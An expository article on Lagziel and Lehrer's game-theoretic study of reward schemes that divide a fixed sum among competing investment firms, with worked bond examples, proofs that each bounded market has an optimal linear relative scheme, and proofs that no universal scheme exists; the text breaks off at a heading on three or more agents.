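# Reward schemes that align self-interested agents with a principal, and why no single scheme works in every market

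## The problem, its terms and a two-firm example

A principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ from hers. For example, shareholders rely on their company's managers, and an investor relies on the firms that manage her savings. The principal can seldom watch the agent's decisions as they happen, so she pays based on results, hoping that an agent pursuing its own pay will also do what is best for her. Whether it does depends on the exact rule that determines pay from results.

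In *Reward Schemes* (2015), the game theorists David Lagziel and Ehud Lehrer studied several agents who compete for shares of one sum of money. They proved that a suitable rule exists for each market, but that no rule with real incentives suits all markets. They had posted a first version, *On the Failures of Bonus Plans*, on the preprint server arXiv in May 2015. The journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published the final version, *Reward schemes*, in its January 2018 issue.

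They were responding to the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and in particular to the gap between what investors want and what is profitable for the funds and brokers who invest on their behalf. They recall that Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, admitted in October 2008 that he had been wrong to presume that self-interest would lead banks to protect their own shareholders. The model also applies outside finance, for example to a manager who expands the divisions of her company according to their annual returns.

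### The terms

Suppose an investor keeps $100,000 with two investment firms and plans to place another $50,000 with them at the end of the year, according to their results. She is the *principal*, the party who sets the reward rule and wants the highest expected earnings. Each firm is an *agent*, which chooses an action to maximise its own expected reward, here the new money it gets to manage. The *market* is the set of assets the agents can choose from, such as a government bond, a share index and a block of flats. Each asset is treated as a random return.

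A *reward scheme* is a rule, announced in advance, that divides a fixed sum among the agents according to their observed results. One example is winner-takes-all, in which whichever firm earns more gets the whole $50,000. Any such scheme makes the firms players in a game, called the *investment game*, because each firm's reward can depend on the other's result as well as its own. Under winner-takes-all, a firm that earned 4% gets everything if its rival earned 3% and nothing if its rival earned 5%.

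To predict what the firms will do, game theorists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Two drivers who both keep to the right are in equilibrium, since neither would gain by being the only one to switch. A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best for an agent whatever the others do. In an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, for example, a student should answer every question, however well the rest of the class does. The drivers have no dominant strategy, because the best side for each depends on which side the other chooses. If every agent has a dominant strategy, those strategies form an equilibrium, and the prediction is fairly safe because no agent has to guess what the others will do.

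### The model

*Reward Schemes* (Lagziel and Lehrer, draft of March 2016) states the model most plainly. There are k agents and a finite market of assets X₁, …, Xₙ, each a random return with a finite mean. Every agent can choose any one asset or any mixture of them. A mixture divides the agent's money among assets, so an agent who puts 60% in X₁ and 40% in X₂ earns 0.6X₁ + 0.4X₂. This differs from the usual meaning of "mixed strategy" in game theory, where the agent would pick one asset at random. The difference matters in the example below.

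At the end of a single period each agent i has a result rᵢ. The principal sees the list of results r = (r₁, …, rₖ) and nothing else. She does not know which assets the agents held, and she need not know what assets exist or how their returns behave. The agents know all of this. Before they choose, she commits in public to a scheme f, which gives agent i the share fᵢ(r) of the sum, subject to two conditions:

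0 ≤ fᵢ(r) ≤ 1 for every agent i, and f₁(r) + … + fₖ(r) = 1.

These conditions require the principal to distribute the whole sum every time, so she cannot punish all the agents at once after a bad year. She can only take from one and give to another. Lagziel and Lehrer defend the restriction as realistic. Most investment firms earn a percentage of the money they manage, so a client has little room to negotiate their pay, but she can always move her money. The same conditions describe a bonus pool of fixed size. Under them, the principal never promises more than she has, and she needs no outside benchmark, such as a stock index.

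Each agent chooses to maximise its expected share, E[fᵢ]. The principal wants every agent to choose an asset, or a mixture of assets, with the highest mean return in the market. In this basic version she is indifferent to risk.

Much of the argument depends on two further assumptions. One is that agents care only about their share of the new money, not about how well they invested the old. Lagziel and Lehrer justify this by arguing that a firm paid a fixed percentage gains from this year's return mainly through the money it attracts next year. But the shares add up to 1 whatever the agents do, so the agents as a group gain nothing from choosing the better asset. Any motive to choose it must come from competition between them, and which choices win that competition depends on the scheme.

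The other assumption is that all agents have the same assets and the same information. Much of the earlier literature on fund managers is about how an investor can tell skilled managers from unskilled ones. Lagziel and Lehrer deliberately set that question aside, so any bad outcome in their model comes from experts who knew of a better choice. The model also has no costly effort or private information, and it covers only one period.

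### Two bonds and a winner who takes all

Lagziel and Lehrer open their argument with an example of two firms and two bonds. The safe bond pays 5% a year for certain. The risky bond pays 5.1% with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.4, so its mean return is 0.6 × 5.1% = 3.06% (the drafts misprint this as 3.006%). No investor who cares about her mean return, or about risk, should want the risky bond. The principal does not know which bonds are available, and she chooses a winner-takes-all reward scheme, with an equal split if the firms tie.

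If a firm and its rival both hold the safe bond, they tie and each gets half the new money. If the firm holds the risky bond instead, it comes out ahead by a tenth of a percentage point with probability 0.6 and falls behind by five points with probability 0.4. Its expected share is therefore 0.6, which raises its expected gain from $25,000 to $30,000 when $50,000 is at stake. How far it falls behind doesn't affect its share, because under winner-takes-all only the order of the results counts.

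The example is slightly more general than the model because it lets firms also care about their own investment results. Each firm puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on its own earnings and a weight 1 − λ on its share of the new money. Earnings are measured as the year-end value of one unit invested, which is 1.05 for the safe bond and, on average, 1.0306 for the risky bond. If a firm holds the risky bond and its rival holds the safe one, the firm's expected payoff is 1.0306λ + 0.6(1 − λ), or 0.6 + 0.4306λ. The table shows Firm 1's expected payoff for each combination of choices, calculated in the same way. The game is symmetric, so Firm 2's payoffs are the same with the roles exchanged.

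| | Firm 2: safe bond | Firm 2: risky bond |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: safe bond | 0.5 + 0.55λ | 0.4 + 0.65λ |
| Firm 1: risky bond | 0.6 + 0.4306λ | 0.5 + 0.5306λ |

Against a rival in the safe bond, Firm 1 prefers the risky bond if

0.6 + 0.4306λ > 0.5 + 0.55λ, that is, if 0.1 > 0.1194λ.

Against a rival in the risky bond, the firm prefers the risky bond if 0.5 + 0.5306λ > 0.4 + 0.65λ, which simplifies to the same inequality. The threshold is thus λ = 0.1/0.1194 = 1/1.194, or about 0.84. Below this threshold, a firm that must put everything in one bond does better with the risky bond whatever its rival does.

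The threshold is high because switching to the risky bond raises the firm's expected share by 0.1 and lowers its mean return by only 0.0194. A firm would decline to switch only if it cared more than five times as much about a unit of its own return as about a unit of share. The example doesn't establish how many real firms fall below the threshold, since λ weighs a return against a share of new money and has no natural scale.

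So both firms buy the risky bond, and they always tie. Both return 5.1% in a good year and zero in a bad year, and in either case the principal splits the $50,000 equally between them. On the $100,000 already with the firms, she expects to earn $3,060 instead of $5,000. She cannot tell from the reports that a certain 5% was available. Lagziel and Lehrer compare this with herding, the tendency of fund managers to copy one another to protect their reputations.

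If λ is positive, each firm would also be better off if both held the safe bond, since 0.5 + 0.55λ exceeds 0.5 + 0.5306λ. At λ = 0.5, each gets 0.775 when both are safe and 0.7653 when both are risky. But a firm that leaves the safe bond while the other keeps it gets 0.8153, and a firm that returns to it while the other stays risky gets 0.725, so the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. At λ = 0, each firm gets half the money either way, so the firms are indifferent and only the principal loses.

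### What changes when the firms can mix

The firms can also split their money between the bonds, so a table with two rows and two columns does not cover all their choices. Let a be the portion that Firm 1 holds in the safe bond and b the portion that Firm 2 holds. If a is smaller than b, Firm 1 finishes ahead whenever the risky bond pays, which happens with probability 0.6, however small the difference between a and b. For example, a firm with 99% in the safe bond beats a rival with 100% in it six years out of ten, by a thousandth of a percentage point.

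This makes it easy to rule out almost every pair of choices below the threshold:

- Suppose that one firm holds less of the safe bond than the other. It can move halfway towards its rival's position, earn a higher mean return and still win with probability 0.6. (If λ is zero it has no reason to move, but then its rival does: by matching it, the rival raises its own share from 0.4 to 0.5.)
- Suppose that both hold the same positive amount of the safe bond. Either firm can hold a sliver less, at a negligible cost in earnings, and raise its expected share from 0.5 to 0.6.

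In the remaining case, neither firm holds any of the safe bond. Buying even a little of it would cut a firm's expected share from 0.5 to 0.4, so a firm that switches at all should switch completely. It would then gain 0.0194λ in earnings and lose 0.1(1 − λ) in share. Below the threshold the loss is larger, so neither firm switches. The only equilibrium is therefore for both firms to hold only the risky bond.

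When λ is above the threshold but below 1, the investment game has no equilibrium in these choices. If both firms are wholly in the risky bond, each now gains by moving wholly to the safe one, which removes the last remaining equilibrium. The arguments against all the other pairs still hold. For example, if both firms are wholly in the safe bond, each wants to hold slightly less of it than the other. If firms could not mix the two bonds, the safe bond would be the dominant choice in this range, and winner-takes-all would serve the principal well.

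The table and the threshold come from the September 2015 draft, which rounds the threshold down to 0.83. The May 2015 version, *On the Failures of Bonus Plans*, makes the stronger claim that both firms choose the risky bond for every λ strictly between 0 and 1. This claim comes from an error in the table. In the two cells where the firms choose different bonds, Lagziel and Lehrer gave each firm the mean return of its rival's bond. A firm's choice then doesn't affect its own earnings, so putting weight on earnings gives it no reason to avoid the risky bond, which seems the better choice at any λ below 1. With the correct returns, firms that care enough about their own earnings do not behave as the May version claims.

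### A scheme for every market, or one scheme for all

Winner-takes-all does harm in the original example, but it can work in a different market. If one number changes, so that the risky bond pays 5.1% with probability 0.4 and nothing with probability 0.6, the firm with more of the safe bond finishes ahead six times out of ten. Both firms then move entirely into the safe bond, as the principal wants. The rule and the firms' selfishness are unchanged, so the difference in outcome comes from the market.

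A scheme works in a given market if the investment game has at least one equilibrium and every equilibrium gives the principal the highest expected return. Lagziel and Lehrer call such a scheme *optimal* for that market. Without an equilibrium, the principal has no prediction to rely on, and if only some equilibria give the highest expected return, the agents may settle on one that doesn't.

There are then two claims that sound alike and differ only in the order of their words:

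1. For every market there is a scheme that works.
2. There is a scheme that works for every market.

Claim 2 implies claim 1, but not the other way around. Similarly, for every number there is a larger one, but no number is larger than all the others. Under claim 1 the principal can fit the scheme to the market, while under claim 2 she must choose the scheme first and use it in any market, including one with assets that did not exist when she wrote the scheme.

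Lagziel and Lehrer prove claim 1 by constructing a scheme that gives every agent an equal basic share, then adds or subtracts an amount proportional to the gap between the agent's result and the average of the others. To set the proportion, the principal must know something about the market, at least a bound on what the assets can yield. They also prove an impossibility result against a modest version of claim 2, in which a *universal* scheme needs only one good equilibrium in each market and may have bad ones too. With two agents, the only universal schemes are those that ignore the results altogether. For three or more agents, they rely on a stronger requirement, *strong universality*, under which every set of choices that is best for the principal must be an equilibrium in every market.

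An equal split regardless of results meets both requirements, but only trivially. No agent can gain by changing its choice, so every set of choices is an equilibrium, including the best and the worst for the principal.

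## Proofs that a known market has an optimal scheme

A winner-takes-all scheme rewards agents only by how their results rank. Lagziel and Lehrer instead make each agent's share depend on how far its result is above or below the others'.

### The linear relative scheme

Suppose the principal knows a number M such that every return in the market lies between −M and M. There are k agents, with results r₁, …, rₖ. The *linear relative scheme* gives agent i the share

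fᵢ(r) = 1/k + (1/(2Mk)) × (rᵢ − r₋ᵢ),

where r₋ᵢ is the average result of the other k − 1 agents. If any result falls outside the bound, every agent gets 1/k, but in this market that cannot happen.

The scheme meets both conditions on a reward scheme. An agent cannot lead or trail the average of the others by more than 2M, so the adjustment is at most 1/k in either direction and the share stays between 0 and 2/k. The shares also always sum to 1, because each result rᵢ adds rᵢ/(2Mk) to its own agent's share and takes the same total amount from the other agents' shares.

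The proof that the scheme is optimal takes only a few lines. Let μᵢ be the mean return of whatever agent i chooses, and μ₋ᵢ the average of the other agents' means. The mean of a difference is the difference of the means, so

E[fᵢ] = 1/k + (μᵢ − μ₋ᵢ)/(2Mk).

Agent i controls only μᵢ. Whatever the others do, it maximizes its expected share by making μᵢ as large as possible, so holding the asset with the highest mean is a dominant strategy. If several assets tie for the highest mean, any mixture of them is equally good and any other choice is worse. So in every equilibrium all agents hold only the best assets, as the definition of an optimal scheme requires.

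The proof doesn't depend on how risky the assets are or whether their returns move together. An agent needs to know which asset has the highest mean, but it can ignore its rivals. The principal needs to know only M, and the same scheme is optimal in every market whose returns stay within that bound. Lagziel and Lehrer suggest that in practice she could use a large estimate of M, such as the highest result of previous years.

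Lagziel and Lehrer concede that a linear rule may look obvious. Economists have long known that a risk-neutral agent with no effort costs makes the best choice for the principal if it gets a share of the output. They consider their benchmark new because the agents produce it themselves. Some fund managers already earn "fulcrum" fees. *Carrot and Stick*, a paper on fund managers' pay, describes these as a proportion of the fund's return above a preset benchmark, with an equal deduction for falling short. The client pays more under such fees in a year when every manager beats the benchmark, whereas the total stays fixed under the linear relative scheme.

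### How strong the incentive is

Lagziel and Lehrer apply the scheme to their two bonds, the safe one that pays 5% and the risky one that pays 5.1% or nothing. They measure returns as the year-end value of one unit invested and set M = 2. With two firms, the scheme multiplies the difference in results by 1/8. If a firm again puts weight λ on its own earnings, each unit of its mean return is worth (1 + 7λ)/8 to it. This is positive for every λ from 0 to 1, so the safe bond is always the dominant choice. The firms therefore have an equilibrium even at the values of λ where winner-takes-all left them without one.

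A dominant strategy may be only slightly better than the alternatives. The safe bond's mean is higher by 0.0194, so choosing it raises a firm's expected share of the $50,000 of new money by 0.0194/8, or 0.24 percentage points, which is $121. The principal can strengthen this incentive by measuring results as net returns, which range from 0 to 0.051, and setting M = 0.051. The scheme then multiplies the difference in means by about 4.9 instead of 1/8, so choosing the safe bond raises the firm's expected share by 9.5 percentage points, or $4,755.

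She can double the incentive again, because only differences between results matter. If she subtracts 0.0255 from every result, the differences stay the same but the results now lie between −0.0255 and 0.0255, so she can halve M. The table shows what a firm gets if it holds the risky bond while its rival holds the safe one.

| Measure of results | M | Share if the risky bond pays | Share if it pays nothing | Expected loss from choosing it | Loss on $50,000 |
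|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end value of one unit | 2 | 50.01% | 49.38% | 0.24 points | $121 |
| Net return | 0.051 | 50.49% | 25.49% | 9.5 points | $4,755 |
| Net return less 0.0255 | 0.0255 | 50.98% | 0.98% | 19.0 points | $9,510 |

For comparison, winner-takes-all rewarded the risky bond with an extra 10 percentage points. To reach the bottom row, the principal must know the lowest and highest possible returns, which is more than Lagziel and Lehrer's scheme requires.

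The size of the incentive matters as soon as an agent has any other reason to prefer the worse asset. Suppose the issuer of the risky bond pays firms a commission for buying it. Let d be the gap between the two means, S the sum that the principal divides, and g the fee that a firm earns each year on the money it manages. By choosing the better asset, a firm expects to attract S × d/(2Mk) more money, which brings in g times that amount as income. A private benefit B from the worse asset therefore outweighs the incentive if

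B > g × S × d/(2Mk).

The same inequality applies if the better asset requires effort worth B from the firm, such as research to find it. With a fee of 1%, the incentive in the table's middle row is worth only $47.55 for each year that the firm keeps the new money. Each firm already manages $50,000 for the principal, so a commission of 0.1% would bring it $50. If the firms expect to keep the new money for just one year, that commission is enough to move both into the risky bond. The principal would then lose an expected $970 on each firm's $50,000.

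The principal could respond by dividing a larger sum, but in models with effort costs a linear rule is usually not the cheapest. *Three Tiers and Thresholds* (2025) studies a setting where a principal pays one agent to recommend investments. There, the best contract earns the principal at most twice as much as the best linear one.

The incentive also shrinks as the number of agents grows. With the two bonds, net returns and M = 0.051, the safe bond is worth 9.5 percentage points to each of two firms, 1.9 points to each of ten and 0.19 points to each of a hundred. The principal cannot fix this by making the scheme steeper, because any slope above 1/(2Mk) would give a negative share to an agent that earns −M while all the others earn M. That agent trails by 2M and has only its basic share of 1/k to lose. However, the incentive is always the same fraction of the basic share, here 19%, so the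 principal can keep each agent's stake the same by increasing the sum in proportion to the number of agents.

### Choosing the bound

The incentive is proportional to 1/M, so a lower M strengthens it, but setting M too low can penalize firms for holding the asset the principal prefers. Suppose that two firms can choose between a sure 5% and an asset that pays 30% or nothing with equal probability. The risky asset has a mean return of 15%, so the principal wants both firms to hold only that asset. She sets M = 0.10 because no one has earned more than 10% before. If a firm then earns 30%, its result lies outside the bound and the scheme gives everyone an equal share. The firm's good years therefore don't raise its share, but its bad years can still lower it.

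In the only equilibrium, each firm puts 20% of its money in the risky asset. It then earns exactly 10% in a good year and 4% in a bad one, for a mean of 7%. Holding more of the risky asset would take the firm over the bound in a good year and leave it further behind in a bad one. The principal gets less than half of the available return.

Some markets have no bound at all. If returns follow a normal distribution, for example, any M will sometimes be too small. For these markets, Lagziel and Lehrer use a *truncated scheme*, which cuts off each result at M before comparing it with the others. Let cut(r) equal r if r lies between −M and M, M if r is higher, and −M if r is lower. Agent i's share is then

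fᵢ(r) = 1/k + (1/(2Mk)) × (cut(rᵢ) − the average of cut(rⱼ) over the other agents).

Each agent now wants the highest mean *after* the cut, whatever the others choose. The principal has to choose M large enough that the cut doesn't rank a worse asset above a better one. With M = 0.10 in the example above, the truncated scheme would lead the firms to the same 20% as before.

How large must M be? Let d be the gap in mean return between the best asset and the next best, and let W be the largest return, positive or negative, that any asset produces in a given year, ignoring its sign. Suppose an agent holds a portion α of its money in inferior assets. By moving that portion into the best asset, it raises its mean return by at least αd before the cut. The cut affects this gain only in years when W exceeds M. In such a year it can wipe out the change in the agent's result, but that change is at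 most 2αW. On average, the cut therefore costs the agent at most 2α × T(M), where T(M) is the mean of W if we count every year with W below M as zero. The move still pays if

T(M) < d/2.

There are finitely many assets, each with a finite mean, so T(M) approaches zero as M grows, and some M satisfies the condition. Lagziel and Lehrer give a longer proof. They find a suitable bound for each combination of portfolios, show that finitely many of these bounds cover every combination, and take the largest.

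We still need to show that an equilibrium exists. Assets with equal means can differ after the cut, so an agent may prefer some of the best assets to others. But its expected share varies continuously with its portfolio, and the set of portfolios is closed and bounded, so some portfolio maximizes that share. This choice doesn't depend on the other agents, so it is a dominant strategy.

The necessary bound depends heavily on how often extreme returns occur. Suppose W is always at least 2% and the gap d is one percentage point. If the probability that W exceeds w is (0.02/w)², the condition holds for any M above 0.16. If the exponent is 1.5 instead of 2, so that extreme returns are more common, M must exceed 2.88. This threshold is 18 times as large, and the slope of the scheme is one-eighteenth as large.

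The principal also needs to know more than in the bounded case. To apply the condition, she must know the tails of the distribution and the gap d, and if she knows that much about the assets, she may well know which one is best. If she doesn't know that much, she can pick an enormous M to be safe, but then the firms gain almost nothing by choosing well.

In the earlier May 2015 version, Lagziel and Lehrer handled extreme returns by resetting an agent's share to 1/k whenever the linear formula took it outside the range from 0 to 2/k. This works for two agents, because both shares leave the range together, but it can fail for three. If M = 1 and the results are 3, 0 and 0, the formula gives shares of 5/6, 1/12 and 1/12. The first share is above the limit of 2/3, so it is reset to 1/3, while the other two stay at 1/12 and half of the money goes to no one. The truncated scheme avoids this problem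 because its adjustments still cancel out after the cut.

### Why the cut must come before the comparison

In the September 2015 version, Lagziel and Lehrer give an example showing that the game can lack an equilibrium if the scheme compares the agents first and then cuts off each difference at M, though this order seems just as natural. The example, which they left out of the March 2016 version, explains why the truncated scheme applies the cutoff before comparing the agents.

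The market in the example has two assets. One always returns 0. The other, Y, takes the values

2ⁿ + (−1)ⁿ(5n − 4)/10 and −2ⁿ + (−1)ⁿ(5n − 4)/10, for n = 1, 2, 3, …,

each with probability 3/(2 × 4ⁿ). The first few pairs are 1.9 and −2.1, 4.6 and −3.4, and 6.9 and −9.1. The mean of Y is exactly 0, so the principal is indifferent between the two assets and would be happy with any equilibrium.

The trouble comes from the mean of Y after a cut, which approaches zero but keeps changing sign as the cut moves outwards. The mean is −0.075 when the cut is at 3, 0.0375 at 5.5, about −0.014 at 12, and about 0.005 at 20.

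Suppose one of two firms holds some portion of its money in Y, and the second holds a portion larger by a small amount ε. The second firm's lead is εY, and cutting εY at M is the same as cutting Y at M/ε and then multiplying by ε. The second firm therefore chooses where to cut Y by choosing ε. It can always find a small ε for which the cut Y has a positive mean, which gives it an expected share above one half. If the first firm already holds only Y, the second has to hold less Y instead, and it looks for a cut that makes the mean negative.

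So each firm can get more than half against any fixed choice by the other. In an equilibrium, each firm would get at least half, because it could get half by copying its rival. The shares sum to 1, so both would get exactly half, and neither could get more by changing its choice. But each firm can get more than half, so the game has no equilibrium.

The truncated scheme avoids the problem because it truncates each firm's own result, so a firm's best portfolio doesn't depend on what its rival holds.

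### Why the share must follow a straight line

Both schemes are linear in an agent's own result, at least within the bound. In the March 2016 version, Lagziel and Lehrer prove that the principal has no alternative if she wants the same kind of guarantee. Fix a bound M, and suppose that in every market with returns strictly between −M and M, a scheme gives every agent a dominant strategy that is also best for the principal. Then, for any fixed results of the other agents, an agent's share must be a straight-line function of its own result. (The printed theorem has the inequality the wrong way round, but the proof uses returns inside the bound.)

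The proof compares a sure return with a gamble. It holds the other agents' results fixed and takes r to be a result higher than all of them. The market contains an asset that always returns r, and a gamble that returns either x, which is higher than r, or y, which is lower. It also contains sure assets that produce the other agents' results.

1. Set the odds so that the gamble's mean is slightly above r. The gamble is now the best asset, so it must be a dominant strategy. The agent's share at r can therefore be no higher than its expected share from the gamble.
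2. Set the odds so that the gamble's mean is slightly below r. The sure return is now the best asset, so the share at r can be no lower than the expected share from the gamble.
3. Let both gaps shrink to zero. The share at r must equal the average of the shares at x and y, weighted by their probabilities.

Since this holds for every such x and y, the share follows a straight line. The low outcome y can lie anywhere below r, so the same line also covers results below those of the other agents.

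If the share curved upwards anywhere, agents would accept a slightly lower mean outcome for a chance at a high one, and if it curved downwards, they would give up some of the mean to reduce their risk. Prizes for first place and bonuses for passing a target both break the rule that the share must rise in a straight line, because they make it jump.

For two agents whom the scheme treats alike, the theorem leaves only one free number. Agent 1's share is a straight line in its own result and, because the shares sum to 1, also a straight line in agent 2's result, so it has the form a + b·r₁ + c·r₂ + e·r₁r₂. Equal treatment means that the shares swap if the results swap. Since they must also sum to 1, a = 1/2, c = −b and e = 0. Agent 1's share is then 1/2 + b(r₁ − r₂), where b can be at most 1/(4M), and at that maximum this is the linear relative scheme at its steepest. For a given M, no other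 scheme that treats both agents alike offers a stronger incentive with the same guarantee, so the weak incentives in the two-bond example do not come from a poor choice of formula.

The guarantee is demanding because it requires dominant strategies in every market within the bound. In a single market, a curved scheme or one with jumps can still work, as winner-takes-all did when the risky bond paid off only 40% of the time.

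### A principal who cares about risk

So far the principal has cared only about her mean return. Lagziel and Lehrer admit that this describes investors poorly, and they extend the result to a principal with a utility function U, which measures how much she values each possible total. If she is risk-averse, U rises more slowly as the total grows, so a loss hurts her more than an equal gain helps.

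The extension puts U inside the linear formula:

fᵢ(r) = 1/k + (1/(2Mk)) × (U(k·rᵢ) − the average of U(k·rⱼ) over the other agents),

where M is now a bound on U. Each agent starts with one unit of the principal's money, so k·rᵢ is the total she would have if every agent had earned agent i's result. The earlier proof carries over with U(k·rᵢ) in place of rᵢ. Each agent maximises the principal's expected utility as if it managed all her money, and all of them choose the portfolio that she would have chosen.

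For example, suppose there are two firms and a principal whose utility is the square root of her total. One asset always turns $1 into $1.05. The other turns it into $1.50 or $0.65 with equal probability, so its mean is $1.075. Under the ordinary linear relative scheme, both firms would put everything in the risky asset. The principal would rather have about 29% of her money in it, and both firms choose that allocation under the extended scheme. The incentive is again small. With M = 2, a firm that puts everything in the risky asset loses about 0.19 percentage points of expected share.

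One of Lagziel and Lehrer's two assumptions about U is that it stays between −M and M for every amount, however large or small. Taken literally, this excludes every risk-averse principal, because a function that curves downwards everywhere and isn't flat must fall without limit at one end. But the proof only uses amounts that the market can produce, so U only needs to stay within the bound over that range.

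The other assumption is that exactly one portfolio is best for the principal. Without it, two agents could choose different portfolios, each ideal if everyone held it, and the combination could be worse. This can happen if the principal likes risk and the two portfolios offset each other, but not if she is risk-averse, because a mixture of two portfolios she likes equally is never worse for her.

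Lagziel and Lehrer also consider risk-averse agents, who dislike variance in their share, and show that it is still an equilibrium for all of them to hold the principal's best portfolio. When they all hold it, their results are identical and each gets exactly 1/k with no risk. An agent that deviates takes on risk without raising its expected share. But the best portfolio is no longer a dominant strategy, because an agent can reduce its risk by copying its rivals, whatever they hold. Lagziel and Lehrer therefore claim only that a good equilibrium exists, and do not rule out bad ones.

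### Agents with different options, and what the model leaves out

In the basic model, every agent has the same assets. Lagziel and Lehrer remark that the results extend easily to agents with different sets of assets, and the formula for the expected share supports this. An agent still controls only its own mean, so its dominant strategy is to choose the best asset available to it. The principal only has to choose an M that covers all the sets.

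But the scheme does little to move money towards the agent with better options. Suppose one firm can earn 10% on average and the other 5%, with net returns and M = 0.2. The better firm's expected share of the new money is 0.5 + 0.05/0.8, or about 56%. Both firms do the best they can with the money they already have, yet on average about 44% of the new money goes to the weaker one. A principal who also cared about next year's return would want to send all the new money to the better firm.

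Lagziel and Lehrer (2018), in *Transferable Deposits as a Screening Mechanism*, add a deposit to the linear relative scheme to keep weaker managers out. If two managers take part, each pays a deposit C and later gets back C × (1 + (rᵢ − rⱼ)/2), along with a percentage fee. With a suitable C, the weaker manager expects to lose more on the deposit than it earns in fees, so it stays out. In their example, the better manager earns 5% for certain, the weaker one breaks even on average, and the fee is 0.5%, so the required deposit is 20.5 cents per dollar under management. The proof requires that no investment can more than double in value and that the managers know each other's abilities. For managers whose abilities are private, Lagziel and Lehrer sketch an auction to set the deposit but only conjecture that it works.

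The 2016 version also left costly effort to later research, although Lagziel and Lehrer expected competition to help. They argued that if most firms work hard, the average rises and an idle firm gains a reason to work hard too. The formula doesn't support this for risk-neutral agents. A firm that raises its mean return by one unit gains 1/(2Mk) in expected share, whether or not its rivals work hard. Their effort lowers its expected share but doesn't change this gain. Comparison with the average could still help risk-averse firms, because it removes the effect of luck they share.

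Repeated choices raise a further difficulty because firms that manage money for years can vary their effort over time. In *Performance Cycles* (2023), Lagziel and Lehrer showed that when a decision maker works repeatedly and is paid based on current and recent past output, the best strategy is to let performance rise and fall in cycles.

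## Proofs that no single scheme suits every market

The linear relative and truncated schemes both contain a bound M, and the principal needs some knowledge of the market to choose it. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that, for two agents, no formula can do without such a bound. Even a universal scheme, which needs only one good equilibrium in each market, must ignore the agents' results altogether.

### The proof for two agents

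Let f₁(a, b) and f₂(a, b) be the shares of Agent 1 and Agent 2 when Agent 1 earns a and Agent 2 earns b. Suppose the scheme is universal, and let x and y be any two results with x < y.

Consider a market with two sure assets, one that always returns x and one that always returns y. The principal wants both agents to hold the asset that returns y, so this must be an equilibrium. Agent 1 therefore cannot gain by dropping to x:

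f₁(y, y) ≥ f₁(x, y).

So a lower result cannot pay more against a rival whose result is y. The proof uses a second pair of assets to show that a higher result cannot pay more either. One asset still always returns y, but the other now usually returns x and, with a small probability q, returns a very large amount z. However small q is, a large enough z gives this second asset the higher mean. It must then be an equilibrium for both agents to hold it, and when they do, their results are always equal.

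If Agent 1 moves to the sure asset, it earns y against its rival's x in an ordinary year and y against z in the rare year. A share can never change by more than 1, so the rare year costs Agent 1 at most q in expected share. Since the move must not pay,

(1 − q) × [f₁(y, x) − f₁(x, x)] ≤ q.

This holds for every q above zero, because the principal's preference for the risky asset survives if z grows as q shrinks. The term in square brackets therefore cannot be positive, which means that

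f₁(x, x) ≥ f₁(y, x).

(In Lagziel and Lehrer's version, the alternative asset falls to x in the rare year instead of staying at y. The argument is the same.)

Agent 2 faces the same two markets, so f₂(y, y) ≥ f₂(y, x) and f₂(x, x) ≥ f₂(x, y). When we add all four inequalities, the left sides total 2, because they contain both agents' shares at (y, y) and at (x, x). The right sides also total 2, because they contain both agents' shares at (x, y) and at (y, x). Since the totals are equal, all four inequalities must be equalities. Agent 1's share is then the same at (x, x), (x, y), (y, x) and (y, y). Since x and y could be any two results, its share is the same for every pair of results.

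A principal who uses an unequal constant split, such as 70% to one firm and 30% to the other every year, also has a universal scheme, and it is just as useless.

Even a small reward for beating a rival can break a scheme. Suppose that two firms split the money equally if they earn the same return, but that a firm earning 1% gets 51% of the money if its rival earns nothing. One asset always returns 1%. The other returns nothing in 199 years out of 200 and 300% in the remaining year, for a mean of 1.5%, so the principal wants both firms to hold it. If both do, each expects half the money. A firm that switches to the sure 1% gets 51% in 199 years out of 200, so it expects at least 50.7% on average, even if it gets nothing in the year of the 300% return. A scheme with a premium of 0.2 percentage points instead of 1 could work in this market, but not in one where the large return is rarer and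 larger.

The problem is that the principal's earnings have no upper limit, but a firm can never win more than the whole prize. The firm therefore gives too little weight to a rare, enormous return, even when that return makes an asset the best in the market.

If the principal requires dominant strategies, the linearity theorem leads to the same conclusion for any number of agents. A linear share that stays between 0 and 1 while returns range from −M to M can have a slope of at most 1/(2M). If the guarantee must hold for every M, the slope must be zero.

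### A truncated scheme in the wrong market

Suppose two firms compete under a truncated scheme with M = 2, and the principal measures results as the year-end value of one unit invested. A steady asset always pays 1.5. A lottery asset pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 10.9, so the principal wants both firms to hold only the lottery asset.

A firm with a portion a in the lottery asset earns 1.5 − 0.5a in an ordinary year and 1.5 + 98.5a in a good one. The good result reaches the cut of 2 when a is 0.5/98.5, or about 0.5%. Raising a increases the firm's mean up to that point. Beyond it, every good year counts as 2, so the firm's mean after the cut is 0.9 × (1.5 − 0.5a) + 0.1 × 2, which falls as a rises. Each firm therefore stops at about 0.5% whatever its rival does, and the principal expects about 1.55 per unit instead of 10.9.

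Raising the bound M only moves the point at which the firms stop. For any M between 1.5 and 100, they hold a portion (M − 1.5)/98.5 in the lottery asset, so they hold only that asset when M reaches 100. The last column of the table shows the cost of raising M, measured by what the same scheme would offer a firm for choosing the safe bond in the earlier two-bond market, where $50,000 was at stake.

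| Bound M | Portion in the lottery asset | Principal's mean per unit | Reward for choosing the safe bond in the two-bond market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.55 | $121 |
| 10 | 8.6% | 2.31 | $24 |
| 50 | 49.2% | 6.13 | $4.85 |
| 100 | 100% | 10.90 | $2.43 |

In the lottery market, the flatter scheme still gives firms a fair incentive. At M = 100, a firm that moves all its money from the steady asset to the lottery asset raises its expected share by 2.35 percentage points, or $1,175. The incentive becomes weak in calmer markets, where the differences in mean are small and M = 100 is far larger than necessary.

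M = 100 can also fail. If the lottery asset paid 10,000 with probability 0.001 and 1 otherwise, its mean would be about 11, but under M = 100 the firms would put only 1% of their money in it, and the principal would expect about 1.59.

### Three or more agents

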